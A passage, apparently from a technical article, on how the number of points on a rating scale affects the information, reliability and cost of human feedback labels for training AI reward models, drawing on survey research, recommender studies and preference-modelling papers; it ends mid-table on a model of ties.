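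Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses, so the proportion can't be recovered. One label of "A" gives an observed proportion of 100%, for which the formula gives an infinite gap. With that single label, pushing the scores further apart also always lowers the training loss, which falls from 0.31 at a score difference of 1 to 0.007 at a difference of 5.

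In practice the scores don't grow without limit. *ResponseRank* explains in an appendix that a neural network tends to give similar scores to similar responses, so the score gap for each pair also depends on the labels of similar pairs. If the training data contain many pairs of a precise answer and a vague one, and raters prefer the precise answer in 73% of them, the network can learn a gap of about 1 even if no pair appears twice. In the paper's experiments on artificial data, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model learned something about the true gaps, but less than a model that also used response times as a sign of preference strength.

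Xing measured how little a single label reveals about the size of a gap. The data came from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known for every choice. One label carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Either bar may be the closer one, so a choice of the left bar is about as likely to come from a large gap as from a small one. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, still very little but hundreds of times more than the label.

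Repeated labels can still mislead, because the proportion depends on the gap divided by the noise. A vote of 55 to 45 may mean that two answers are nearly equal, or that one has a serious flaw most raters miss, such as a plausible but wrong citation. In the experiment with the bars, the effect of a given gap on people's choices varied sixfold from person to person.

Differences in noise between pairs can reverse a ranking. Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true qualities are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because the flaw in C is obvious next to B but hard to spot next to A. The majority is right about every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks B above A, because B's large margin over C raises its score. Collecting more labels of the same kind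 would not correct the ranking.

Whitfill and Slocum add that proportions measure how visible a difference is, which may have little to do with how important it is. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerously wrong advice if they can tell which is which. Both pairs produce votes of almost 100%, so Bradley-Terry gives them similar gaps. A team that needs to know that the medical error matters more has to ask raters directly.

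### When the assumptions fail

The information table rests on the assumptions that quality and error are normally distributed, that the thresholds are well placed, and that raters are no noisier on a longer scale.

Normal distributions are a reasonable starting point for overall quality. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for over 25,000 pairs. After adjustment for differences between labelers, the amounts had a single peak and tails that fell away quickly. They did not follow a logistic distribution, which Whitfill and Slocum treat as evidence against Bradley-Terry. But Bradley-Terry assumes logistic errors when raters judge a given pair and doesn't require any particular distribution of gaps across pairs, so the result is more informative about the pairs in the dataset than about the model.

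Some qualities are nearly binary, such as whether a proof is valid or whether a citation exists. If the responses form two well-separated groups, one threshold between them captures nearly all the information, and extra points on the scale mostly record noise.

*IntelliAsk* (2026), a project that trains a model to ask good questions about research papers, may be an example. Its annotators first rated questions from 1 to 5 on effort, evidence and grounding, and after a quarter of the work, more than 85% of the ratings were 1s or 5s. If the annotators' impressions were normally distributed and they simply avoided the middle of the scale, the information at a reliability of 0.8 would fall from 0.96 bits to about 0.62, less than a well-used three-point scale provides. If the questions really were either good or bad, the annotators lost little by rating this way. A designer who sees this pattern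 can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right, and so should look at some of the responses before changing the scale.

A badly placed threshold loses the most information on short scales. If raters are so strict that only the top 7% of responses get a yes, the information per label drops from 0.51 bits to about 0.17 at a reliability of 0.8. A misplaced threshold matters less on a five-point scale because the other three thresholds still separate responses. The heart reactions in Han and colleagues' data are an extreme case of a strict threshold.

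Whether a longer scale makes raters noisier is the hardest of the three assumptions to check. More options could confuse raters or lead them to invent distinctions they cannot repeat. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for AI-generated video, argues that forcing raters to assign borderline cases to one of several points adds noise. It contrasts a multi-level video dataset, where chance-corrected agreement in one trial was below 0.1, with yes-or-no checklists, where annotators agreed about 89% of the time.

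These figures don't show that the longer scale made the raters' impressions noisier. The 89% includes agreement by chance, so it can't be compared with the other figure. Agreement also falls on a longer scale when the noise stays the same, as it did for the rater in the earlier example.

The formula can be used to calculate how much rater noise would have to increase to cancel the benefit of a longer scale. At a reliability of 0.8, the standard deviation of raters' errors would have to rise by about 80% to cancel the gain from going from two points to five, but only by 9% to cancel the gain from going from five to seven. At a reliability of 0.5, the figures are 37% and 4%. The case for five points over two is therefore fairly robust, but slight confusion among raters could make seven points worse than five.

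Noise can also be great enough to make a two-point scale a sensible choice. *On Quantizer Design for Distributed Bayesian Estimation in Sensor Networks* (2014) proves that when reliability is below about 0.33, the best use of a fixed number of bits is to collect one bit from each of many sensors. This applies only partly to raters, because a project pays for their time, not for the bits they produce.

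Finally, a distinction can carry information without mattering to anyone. *Maximum Versus Meaningful Discrimination in Scale Responses* (Viswanathan and Sudman, 1992) separates the number of levels people can reliably tell apart from the number they normally use when they think about a subject. Someone who thinks of breakfast cereals as either high or low in calories may still be able to rate them consistently on a five-point scale, but the difference between a 4 and a 5 may not affect what they buy. The paper suggests finding the number of levels people normally use before writing the scale, by asking them to sort a set of items into as many groups as they like. For chatbot answers, a designer could ask a few raters to sort 30 responses by helpfulness. If most make three piles, the extra bits from a seven-point scale may describe differences that users would never notice.

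## Survey experiments on scales of 2 to 101 points

Survey researchers have been running experiments for about a century on whether people's ratings become noisier on longer scales. The psychologist Symonds recommended seven points in 1924. Most later studies favor scales of roughly five to ten points over scales of two to four. The evidence against very short scales is much stronger than the evidence for any particular longer one, and some of it depends on conditions that do not hold when people rate chatbot answers.

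### The same questions on eleven scales

Preston and Colman asked 149 people, 134 of them students at the University of Leicester, to think of a store or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated its overall quality from 0 to 100. They then rated five aspects of it, such as cleanliness and promptness of service, on every scale length from 2 to 11 points and on a 101-point scale. On the shorter scales, people circled one of a row of numbers with labels only at the ends, "very poor" and "very good". On the 101-point scale, they wrote a number. Everyone got the eleven sets of questions in a different random order, and 129 people filled in the whole questionnaire again one to three weeks later.

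In the table, retest reliability is the correlation between the first and second answers. Consistency (Cronbach's alpha) measures how strongly the answers to the five questions correlate with one another, and validity is the correlation between the total of those answers and the overall rating. The last two columns show the respondents' average ratings of the scales, out of 100.

| Points | Retest reliability | Consistency | Validity | Easy to use | Lets me express my feelings |
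|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 79 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 81 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 82 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 84 | 64 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 81 | 63 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 82 | 69 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 82 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 81 | 73 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 83 | 76 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 77 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 74 | 79 |

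Retest reliability differed significantly in 15 of the 55 possible pairs of the eleven scales, where chance alone would produce about three. The two-point scale was significantly less reliable than the scales with six to ten points, the three-point scale less reliable than those with six to eleven, and the four-point scale less reliable than those with eight or nine. The five-point scale did not differ significantly from any other, so we can't tell from this study whether seven points are more reliable than five. The scales did not differ significantly in consistency or validity.

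The 101-point scale was significantly less reliable than the 8- and 9-point scales. Its length may have added noise, but the difference could also come from having respondents write down a number instead of circling one. The validity column may overstate the 101-point scale's validity, since the overall rating also ran from 0 to 100.

The difference is clearer in single answers. For each question, Preston and Colman correlated a person's answer on one scale with that person's total for the same question across all eleven scales. The average correlation was 0.87 for two points, 0.90 for three, 0.95 for five and 0.97 for seven, and the correlations for two, three and four points were all significantly lower than those for longer scales. The pattern is nearly the same in Max's figures for rounding. If people rounded one unchanging impression to fit each scale, their answers would correlate with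 that impression at 0.80, 0.90, 0.96 and 0.98. The two-point correlation Preston and Colman found is higher than this, probably because each total includes the answer itself.

Respondents found the short scales quick to use but rated the two-point scale 18 out of 100 for letting them express their feelings. Preston and Colman recommend 7, 9 or 10 points in general, and 5 or even 3 when time is short.

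Answering the same questions on eleven scales in a row could have bored people or led them to copy their earlier answers. In *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019), Simms, Zelazny and colleagues avoided this by randomly assigning 1,358 students to versions of a personality questionnaire with different numbers of response options. Scales with two to five options were less precise than those with six, and adding more options brought no further gain. Correlations with outside measures did not follow the same pattern, so the extra precision did not clearly make the scores more valid.

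### Why some studies found no difference

Matell and Jacoby (1971), by contrast, compared scales of 2 to 19 points and found that neither reliability nor validity depended on the number of points, according to Preston and Colman. Their results implied that researchers could collapse answers from a long scale into two or three points without reducing either.

One reason studies disagree is that questionnaires usually add up several answers. Rounding pushes some answers up and others down, so much of the error cancels in the total. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, simulated questionnaires with 30 questions and two to nine options each. Reliability and validity improved with every added option, but only slightly beyond seven, and they put the best number between four and seven.

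With 30 questions, even yes-or-no answers can produce a reliable total. Suppose the answers to any two questions correlate at 0.5 on a continuous scale. If the answers follow a normal distribution, converting them to yes or no by splitting at the average lowers that correlation to 0.33. But the total of 30 yes-or-no answers still has a reliability of 0.94, compared with 0.97 for 30 continuous answers. A researcher who looks only at totals could reasonably conclude that a two-point scale is enough.

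The same effect appears, though smaller, in Preston and Colman's data. The consistency of five answers was 0.81 with two points and 0.85 with seven. These figures imply that a single answer would have a reliability of about 0.46 with two points and 0.53 with seven, so the gap nearly doubles. The single-answer figures are more relevant to AI feedback because a chatbot response often gets only one label for each quality.

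In *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* (1991), Alwin and Krosnick estimated the reliability of each of 96 attitude questions from surveys that interviewed the same people three times. Questions with more options tended to be more reliable. The questions also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it does not depend on adding together answers to different questions.

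Results also depend on how much people's opinions vary. Masters (1974), in *The Relationship Between Number of Response Categories and Reliability of Likert-Type Questionnaires*, gave graduate students in education two questionnaires with two to seven options per question. More options could raise reliability when total scores varied little on a short scale, but seemed to make no difference when opinion was widely divided. Two options are enough to separate two opposing camps. Scores for a chatbot whose answers are all fairly good would also tend to vary little on a short scale, so extra points are more useful there, provided raters can tell the answers apart.

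### Does noise grow with the number of points?

In simulations, reliability tends to rise and then level off as scale points are added, but in some experiments it falls again on long scales. The simulations' assumptions about noise may explain the difference.

Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer (1985), in *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories on Levels of Interrater Reliability*, simulated two clinicians rating the same 200 cases on scales of 2 to 100 points. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which corrects for chance. The correlation rose steeply up to seven points and then barely changed. In one condition, it was 0.54 at seven points and 0.59 at 100.

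In that condition, the simulated clinicians gave exactly the same score 60% of the time, whatever the length of the scale. If they used all k points equally often, they would agree by chance in 1/k of cases, so the corrected agreement would be roughly

(0.6 − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

This gives 0.20 for two points, 0.53 for seven and 0.60 for 100. The last two values almost exactly match the simulation's results, so the leveling-off comes mostly from the correction for chance. Real raters choose exactly the same point less often as the scale gets longer. Under the noise model used earlier, two raters with a reliability of 0.8 would choose the same point on a 100-point scale only about 3% of the time. The simulation shows that raters who agreed equally often on every scale would gain little from more than seven points, but it cannot show how real raters respond to longer scales.

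Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, simulated both possibilities, using the model of impressions, errors and thresholds described above. When noise stayed constant, the benefit of extra points leveled off between five and ten. When noise grew with the number of points, accuracy peaked and then fell. The peak came at seven points for slow growth, five for medium growth and four for fast growth. Averaging three questions instead of one made the scores more accurate but did not change the best number of points.

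These best lengths depend on Sun and colleagues' strong assumption that noise is proportional to the number of points. In all three cases, a rater with 20 points was ten times as noisy as one with two. Preston and Colman's results suggest that noise does not keep growing like this. If it grew at even the slowest of the three rates up to 101 points, one answer would have a reliability of about 0.14 and the total of five answers about 0.44, but their 101-point scale had a retest reliability of 0.90.

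People may avoid the extra noise by ignoring most of a long scale. In a review of survey research, *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, DeCastellarnau (2017) reports that people often round to multiples of 5 when they can give any number. In *Do Too Many Response Options Confuse People?*, Lewis and Sauro describe an eight-question telephone survey in which people used, on average, 2.9 different points of a five-point scale, 3.6 of a seven-point scale and 4.0 of a ten-point scale. But Kutscher and Eid (2020), who studied ratings of job satisfaction, warn that too many options can also push people into fixed habits of answering, which lowers data quality.

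Lewis and Sauro, who work in user research, think the worry about long scales is mistaken. They know of no evidence that reliability falls as numeric scales get longer, and cite the psychometrician Jum Nunnally's argument that adding points increases the variance from real differences faster than the variance from error. Preston and Colman's 101-point result is some evidence against this view, though the change of format weakens it. Nunnally's argument holds if a rater's noise stays the same as points are added, but fails if the extra options confuse the rater enough.

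Confusion could cancel the benefit of a finer scale and still be too small for most of these experiments to detect. A 9% rise in noise would cancel the advantage of seven points over five, but it would lower the reliability of the rater's impressions only from 0.80 to 0.77. In a study of 129 people, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.73 to 0.85. So it is unsurprising that reviews settle on ranges. Sleegers's *Response Options* lists reviews that recommend five to eight points, five to nine, and seven.

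### Verbal labels and two-sided scales

Some of the problems with long scales may come from their wording. Lewis and Sauro give the example of a frequency scale that offers both "often" and "fairly often". People may have no stable idea of the difference, even if they remember well how often they do something. A numbered scale with labels only at the ends avoids this problem, but each person then has to decide what a 4 means.

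Weng (2004) tested both designs and concluded that labeling every point was likely to raise retest reliability. Lewis and Sauro point out that the benefit appeared in only one of the study's two data sets. DeCastellarnau's wider review counts verbal labels among the features that affect data quality. For AI feedback, another reason to label every point is that different raters need to use the same standard. HelpSteer2's definitions are more useful for this than adverbs, because "partially helpful but misses the overall goal" describes something a rater can check. A team probably should not offer seven points unless it can write seven definitions that its own members can tell apart.

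The best length may also depend on whether the scale is one-sided or two-sided. A one-sided scale runs from none of a quality to a great deal, such as "not helpful" to "extremely helpful", while a two-sided scale has opposites at its ends. Krosnick and Tahk (2008) combined 706 tests of reliability from thirty studies. According to their abstract, reproduced in Researchscape's *The Case for 5 Point Unipolar Scales* (2017), one-sided scales did best with five points and two-sided scales with seven, and a neutral midpoint helped on two-sided scales. *Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs* (Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas, 2009) also found that seven points worked better than three, five or nine on two-sided scales.

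This makes sense if people can easily say which side they are on and then need a few levels to show how strongly. Seven points give three levels on each side, and five give only two. By this reasoning, an absolute rating of helpfulness would have five points, and a comparison graded from "A much better" to "B much better" would have about seven. But DeCastellarnau found too little research to say whether choosing a one-sided or two-sided scale affects data quality, so the rule is only a starting point.

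Malhotra and colleagues split the two-sided question into steps, asking first for the direction and then for the strength. DeCastellarnau cites studies in which such questions gave better measurements than a single long scale. A feedback interface could likewise ask which response is better and then by how much.

### From restaurants to chatbot answers

"Reliability" has a different meaning in most of these surveys than it does for ratings of chatbot answers. Preston and Colman's respondents each chose a place to rate, so a high score could come from an excellent restaurant or a generous diner. If the diner was just as generous two weeks later, that generosity raised the retest reliability. An opinion survey can treat such stable differences between people as part of what it measures. But when different raters score different chatbot answers, differences in their generosity are noise, and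 a scale that captures them more exactly does not improve the labels.

The respondents were also giving their own opinions of familiar places, in answer to questions a few words long. Someone rating an AI system's answer may have to read several pages, check facts and apply written guidelines. Many errors happen before the rater chooses a score. A rater who misses a false claim will score the answer too high whether the scale has three points or nine. If such errors make raters less reliable than survey respondents, the calculations in the previous section favor a shorter scale than Preston and Colman's 7, 9 or 10 points.

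The rounding results should carry over better, since a two-point scale is just as coarse for a chatbot answer as for a restaurant. It is much less certain that seven points would be better than five.

Psychiatric assessment is closer to grading AI behavior, because clinicians judge someone else against written criteria. Cicchetti and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Remington and others that compared three scales for recording symptoms. One had two points (absent or present), one had three (absent, mild to moderate, or severe), and one ran from 0 to 100. All three were equally reliable. Cicchetti and colleagues think the result was probably specific to that sample, but it is a reason to try a three-point scale alongside a five-point one on real responses, especially where the guidelines describe only three levels that raters can recognize.

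## Time, effort and response rates

A finer scale can make each label more informative but still be a bad choice if raters take much longer to answer or skip more questions. For paid raters who read long responses, the extra information is usually worth the extra time. For volunteers who give feedback by pressing a button, the loss of answers can outweigh the added detail.

### Seconds per rating

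Sparling and Sen (2011), in *Rating*, timed people using four rating scales in an online survey that 348 people completed. Participants rated movies they had seen and the helpfulness of Amazon product reviews, using a single "like" button, thumbs up or down, five stars, and a 100-point slider in random order. They gave 12,847 ratings in total.

| | Like button | Thumbs | Five stars | Slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
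| Seconds per movie | 3.12 | 3.91 | 4.09 | 5.13 |
| Seconds per product review | 13.59 | 15.47 | 16.39 | 17.06 |
| Share of items rated | 39.4% | 73.9% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| Satisfaction with the scale (1 to 5) | 2.78 | 3.48 | 4.17 | 2.56 |

The times are averages over all the items on a page, including items that people skipped. Stars took about 5% longer than thumbs for movies and 6% longer for reviews, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. The slider was significantly slower than both. People rated few items with the like button because they couldn't use it to record a dislike.

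Sparling and Sen suggest that people rate in two stages. First they remember or read the item, and then they evaluate it and choose a rating. The scale mainly affects the second stage, so it changes the total time by a smaller percentage when the first stage is long. The slider took 31% longer than thumbs for movies, which people only had to remember, but 10% longer for reviews, which they had to read.

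The slider added 1.6 seconds per review shown and 1.2 seconds per movie shown. But people rated 81% of the reviews and only 56% of the movies, so the slider added about two seconds per rating in both cases. We would expect this if the time people spend reading an item doesn't depend on the scale.

People also took about 2.5 seconds longer to rate reviews they gave three stars than reviews they gave one. Review length had less effect on rating time when people gave one or five stars, so Sparling and Sen think people read faster once they recognize a very good or very bad review. A rater who did this with a chatbot's answer could miss a mistake near the end.

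Practice affected rating time more than the scale did. The average fell from 12.5 seconds per item on the first page of ratings to 8.4 on the fourth, a larger drop than the difference between the like button and the slider. A team that timed all its raters on thumbs first and stars second could easily mistake the effect of practice for an advantage of stars.

Two scales can take equally long and still differ in mental effort. To measure effort, Sparling and Sen added a button that slowly turned red in the corner of the screen, and timed how long people took to notice and click it. People reacted fastest when rating with the like button. Reaction times with thumbs, stars and the slider did not differ significantly, though for reviews people reacted slightly faster with the slider than with thumbs. The results therefore don't settle whether a finer scale is more tiring. Participants also earned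 points for speed, which may have hidden some of the effort.

### Labeling time in AI feedback

Judging AI responses usually involves much more reading than judging a product review. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to compare pairs of long answers to difficult questions about a document. Choosing between the two answers took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes. The full procedure, in which annotators also marked about five good or bad passages in each response and ticked reasons for each, took 455 seconds, only 9% longer.

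CH-Wang and colleagues think the difference was small because even the simple choice required careful reading and thought. Picking one of five strengths is far less work than marking passages, so it should add well under 9% on a task like this.

A less reliable comparison found a larger increase in time. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports 45.2 seconds per example for binary comparisons and 52.8 seconds for a five-point scale, an increase of 17%. A third interface, with sliders for how much the annotator supported and opposed each response, took 38.1 seconds, though setting several sliders probably isn't faster than choosing A or B. Each interface had its own group of five annotators, and Du gives no error ranges, so one or two quick people could have produced the differences.

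The same experiment has some of the few figures on fatigue. Quality declined by 0.08 per hour with binary comparisons, 0.06 with the five-point scale and 0.03 with the sliders. If the pattern is real, forcing people to choose on close calls may tire them more than letting them express doubt. Each group had only five people, so the result is a reason to track quality over a shift but is too weak to favor one scale.

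*onPanda* (2026), a study of annotation tools, used a better design for measuring time. Every group of prompts went through all three methods, the order of the methods rotated, and no annotator saw the same prompt twice. This balances out differences in annotator skill, prompt difficulty and practice. The study reports both the median time, which a few very hard prompts barely affect, and the mean, which determines what a project pays.

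If raters spend most of their time reading, projects should try to cut labeling costs by making the reading easier before removing points from the scale. *DxHF* (2025) takes this approach with an interface that links and highlights similar claims in two responses so that raters can find the differences more easily.

### Information per second

*How Many Bits Per Rating* (Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) combined speed and information into one measure, bits per second. It studied recommender systems, the software that suggests movies or products based on a person's ratings.

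The difficulty is that nobody can observe a person's true preference, so there is nothing to compare a rating with. Kluver and colleagues used two ratings of the same movie by the same person, given some time apart. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the preference is the only thing that connects them. Anything the first rating reveals about the second must then also be information about the preference. By the data processing inequality,

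information shared by the two ratings ≤ information in one rating about the preference

If half of all answers on a two-point scale are yes, and people give the same answer 86% of the time when asked again, the two answers share about 0.42 bits of information. Each answer therefore carries at least that much about the preference.

The estimate can be too high if people remember their first rating and repeat it, because the two ratings then share an error as well as a preference. A change of taste between the ratings makes the estimate too low.

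Kluver and colleagues applied the method to data from an earlier movie-rating experiment by Cosley and others. They estimated 0.423 bits of information per rating for a two-point scale, 0.825 for six points and 0.813 for ten. Going from two points to six nearly doubled the information, but going from six to ten added none, much as the earlier calculation for noisy raters would predict.

They then divided these figures by rating times based on Sparling and Sen's survey and got 0.108 bits per second for the two-point scale and 0.188 for the ten-point scale. By this estimate, a minute of rating yields 74% more information on the ten-point scale.

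The figures for bits and seconds come from different people in different studies, and in 2012 Kluver and colleagues knew of no experiment that had compared scales by collecting repeated ratings on each. The ten-point figure also implies a time of about 4.3 seconds per movie, although Sparling and Sen did not test a ten-point scale. But even at the slider's 5.13 seconds, a ten-point scale would yield 0.158 bits per second, still well above the rate for thumbs.

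### When a finer scale pays

A finer scale pays if its gain in information exceeds its cost in time and lost answers:

(bits per label, fine ÷ coarse) > (time per label, fine ÷ coarse) × (answers received, coarse ÷ fine)

Paid raters normally answer every question, so the last ratio is 1. Volunteers' time costs the project nothing, so the time ratio can be ignored, and a slow scale is a problem only if it makes people less likely to answer.

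Suppose paid raters take three minutes to read a response and give a yes or no, and their reliability is 0.5. They produce 20 labels an hour at 0.28 bits each, or 5.6 bits an hour. If a five-point scale with written definitions adds ten seconds per response, they produce about 19 labels an hour at 0.44 bits each, or 8.3 bits an hour. Each label takes 6% longer but carries 57% more information. The five-point scale would yield more information per hour as long as it added less than about 100 seconds per response.

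The choice between five points and seven is much closer. If the two extra definitions add another five seconds, an hour of rating yields 8.7 bits instead of 8.3. A 4% increase in rater noise would more than cancel this gain, so on long responses the choice depends much more on whether raters can use the extra points than on the extra time.

The extra time a finer scale takes matters more when raters have little to read. If it added two seconds to a four-second judgement, such as the video comparisons made by Christiano and colleagues' contractors, each judgement would have to provide 50% more information to match the coarser scale's information per second.

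### Volunteers and buttons

In Sparling and Sen's survey, people rated 94% as many items with stars as with thumbs. The difference can be far larger on a real website, where users haven't agreed to rate anything. Netflix replaced its five stars with thumbs up and thumbs down in April 2017. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* reports that ratings activity rose by 200%, or tripled, in tests.

The break-even rule leads to opposite conclusions in these two cases. Suppose a thumbs button collects 1,000 answers at 0.423 bits each, or 423 bits in total. If a star rating carries about 0.82 bits, close to Kluver and colleagues' estimates for six- and ten-point scales, a star scale needs at least 516 answers to match that total.

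| | Answers | Total information |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | 1,000 | 423 bits |
| Stars, if 94% as many people answer (survey) | 940 | 771 bits |
| Stars, if a third as many people answer (Netflix) | 333 | 273 bits |

The shorter scale may not explain all of Netflix's increase. Many members were confused about what the stars did, because on shopping and review sites a star rating goes into a public average. Netflix used the stars only to personalize suggestions, and people seemed to understand this better with thumbs. By the figures above, thumbs still do better than stars if the shorter scale accounts for about half of the increase.

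YouTube dropped stars for a different reason. Its users rarely chose the middle of the scale. In *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* (September 2009), YouTube showed that most rated videos had five stars and asked whether thumbs would be more effective. It announced the change six months later in *New video page launches for all users* (2010). A YouTube manager told eWeek that viewers had given five stars to more than 90% of videos and one star to most of the rest.

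If 90% of ratings are fives, 5% are ones and the rest are spread evenly across the middle, a rating can carry at most about 0.65 bits, even without noise. If raters used all five points equally, it could carry about 2.3 bits. A thumbs up or down that separated fives from all other ratings would keep up to 0.47 of the 0.65 bits, so YouTube lost little information by switching from stars to thumbs.

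But this pattern depended on who chose to answer. YouTube observed that viewers rated great videos and didn't bother to rate the others. Paid raters have to judge mediocre responses too, so the middle points of a scale may be much more useful to them.

Peska and Balcar (2022), in *The Effect of Feedback Granularity on Recommender Systems Performance*, compared the effects of having fewer ratings and having fewer points on the rating scale. They rounded large collections of ratings from the book site LibraryThing and the movie site MovieLens to coarser scales. They also deleted ratings at random, keeping between 50% and 95% of them, to imitate users who answer less often. Then they trained four recommendation algorithms on each version and checked how well the recommendations matched what people liked.

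Some algorithms did slightly better with finer ratings, but having even slightly fewer ratings usually did more harm than having fewer points on the scale. Peska and Balcar suggest two explanations: most ratings fell on a few popular values, and the algorithms could separate moderately liked items from irrelevant ones but not from highly liked ones.

This seems to conflict with Kluver and colleagues' finding that ratings on coarse scales lead to less informative predictions, but the two studies measured different things. A recommender can produce a good list without predicting exactly how much someone will like each item on it.

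The recommender result applies only partly to AI feedback. People mostly rate movies they chose to watch, so the fact that someone rated a movie is itself informative, and deleting the rating removes that information too. When a project assigns responses to paid raters, the existence of a label is not evidence of a response's quality. A reward model may also need to distinguish good responses from excellent ones, which the recommender algorithms failed to learn to do.

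Feedback from chatbot users is closer to the Netflix case, but more responses do not always mean more information. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies the comparisons that ChatGPT sometimes asks users to make between two answers. These comparisons could provide a huge amount of data, but nobody checks whether a user has read both answers. The paper's method estimates how attentive each user is and filters the labels accordingly. A team that tests a simpler button should check the quality of the extra responses as well as their number.

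In 2022, Netflix added some detail back with a double thumbs-up because, as it explains in *Two Thumbs Up*, people's feelings can go beyond liking or disliking. A chatbot could get a similar benefit by showing everyone the two thumbs, then asking those who press one an optional question about how good or bad the answer was. People who skip the question would still have given a usable label.

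## Adding a middle option

The smallest addition to a two-point scale is a third answer in the middle. For raters with a reliability of 0.5, the earlier calculation gives about a third more information per label, assuming the middle answer always stands for the middle of the scale. But raters also choose it when they can't tell which response is better, when both are bad, or when a response is correct but useless. A reward model trained on labels that mix these meanings can learn something false.

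### Four meanings of one button

Suppose four people rating answers to the egg question all press the middle of three buttons. The first three are comparing two answers, and the fourth is judging a single sentence.

| What the rater sees | Why they press the middle button | A clearer button | What training can do with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Up to a week" and "about seven days" | The answers are equal | "About equal" | Bring the two scores together |
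| "Up to a week" and "up to three weeks" | They don't know which is right | "I can't tell" | Nothing, until another rater judges the pair |
| "Up to a year" and "forever, if you salt them" | Both answers are bad | "Both are bad" | Lower both scores |
| "Eggs are a popular breakfast food" | The sentence is true but no help | "Fine, but adds nothing" | Penalize padding, or ignore it |

If "Tie" is the only middle option on the comparison screen, the first three raters leave identical records. The second record is the most harmful because it trains the reward model to give a right answer and a wrong one the same score. The third omits what the rater knew, and the tie can't lower both scores because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between them.

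Some projects already separate these meanings, such as BigCodeArena, a site where people compare AI-written programs, which has one button for "Tie" and another for "Both Bad". Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, discards both kinds of vote when comparing models, since neither indicates a winner. A team training a reward model could instead keep "Both Bad" as a low absolute rating of each response.

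### Neutral steps in math solutions

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI project, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to check math solutions one step at a time. Labelers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 AI-written solutions as positive, neutral or negative. Their instructions defined a positive step as one that was correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, contained only computation that was easy to verify, and made progress toward the solution. The middle label, neutral, was for steps that met the same standards but made no progress. Every other step was negative. For example, after the line 5x = 6x − 14, "this is a linear equation" would be neutral, "so x = 14" positive and "so x = 2" negative.

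The body of the paper instead describes neutral labels as a sign of ambiguity, which labelers might use for a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. Under the instructions, a misleading step would probably count as negative, because it isn't reasonable. So the neutral label had more than one meaning even though it had a written definition.

The reward model predicted the probability of each label for each step. Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct, so they had to decide whether a neutral step counted as correct. They tried both options, using the reward model to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The chosen solution had the right final answer 78.2% of the time when neutral counted as correct and 77.4% when it didn't. When they scored each solution by its worst step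 instead, the figures were 77.6% and 77.8%. The largest gap was about four problems, so the choice made no clear difference.

That result doesn't show that labelers could have done without the neutral button. Every version used the same reward model, trained on all three labels, and the test checked only final answers, which a useless step doesn't change. A team that wanted shorter solutions might well need the label. The label also had a practical role early in the project, when labelers built solutions by choosing among suggested steps. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded sensible but made no progress. OpenAI then switched to complete solutions, and labelers read past positive and neutral steps alike until they reached the first negative one.

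Later step labels have used only two grades, correct and incorrect. In follow-up experiments, Lightman and colleagues used the large reward model to label data for smaller ones. They counted a step as incorrect if its probability of being negative was above 20%, and as correct otherwise. In *ToolComp*, a test of AI systems that combine tools such as search and a calculator, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark each step as correct or incorrect and rewrite any incorrect step before the system continued. Two labels fit this procedure well because the annotator either lets the system go on or repairs the step.

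### A comparison model with ties

Ordinary Bradley-Terry leaves no room for a tie. In 1967, Rao and Kupper extended it by assuming that a judge can't perceive very small differences. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the model and use it to train language models. If d is the score difference r(A) − r(B), then

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − α))

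P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(−d − α))

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The tie parameter α is the smallest perceived difference that a rater reports as a preference. This is the earlier picture of a graded comparison with two thresholds, at −α and α. If α is zero, nobody ever ties and the formula becomes Bradley-Terry again.

Papers often give the parameter as e^α. Chen and colleagues set this to 3, which makes α about 1.1. At this setting, two equally good responses tie half the time. Responses whose scores differ by 1 tie 42% of the time, and those whose scores differ by 4 tie about 5% of the time.

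The rater who saw "up to a week" and "about seven days" might pick A if forced to choose. The table shows the training loss for that label and for a tie, at three possible score differences.

| Score difference | Loss if the label is "A" (Bradley-Terry) | Loss if the label is "Tie" (Rao-Kupper) |
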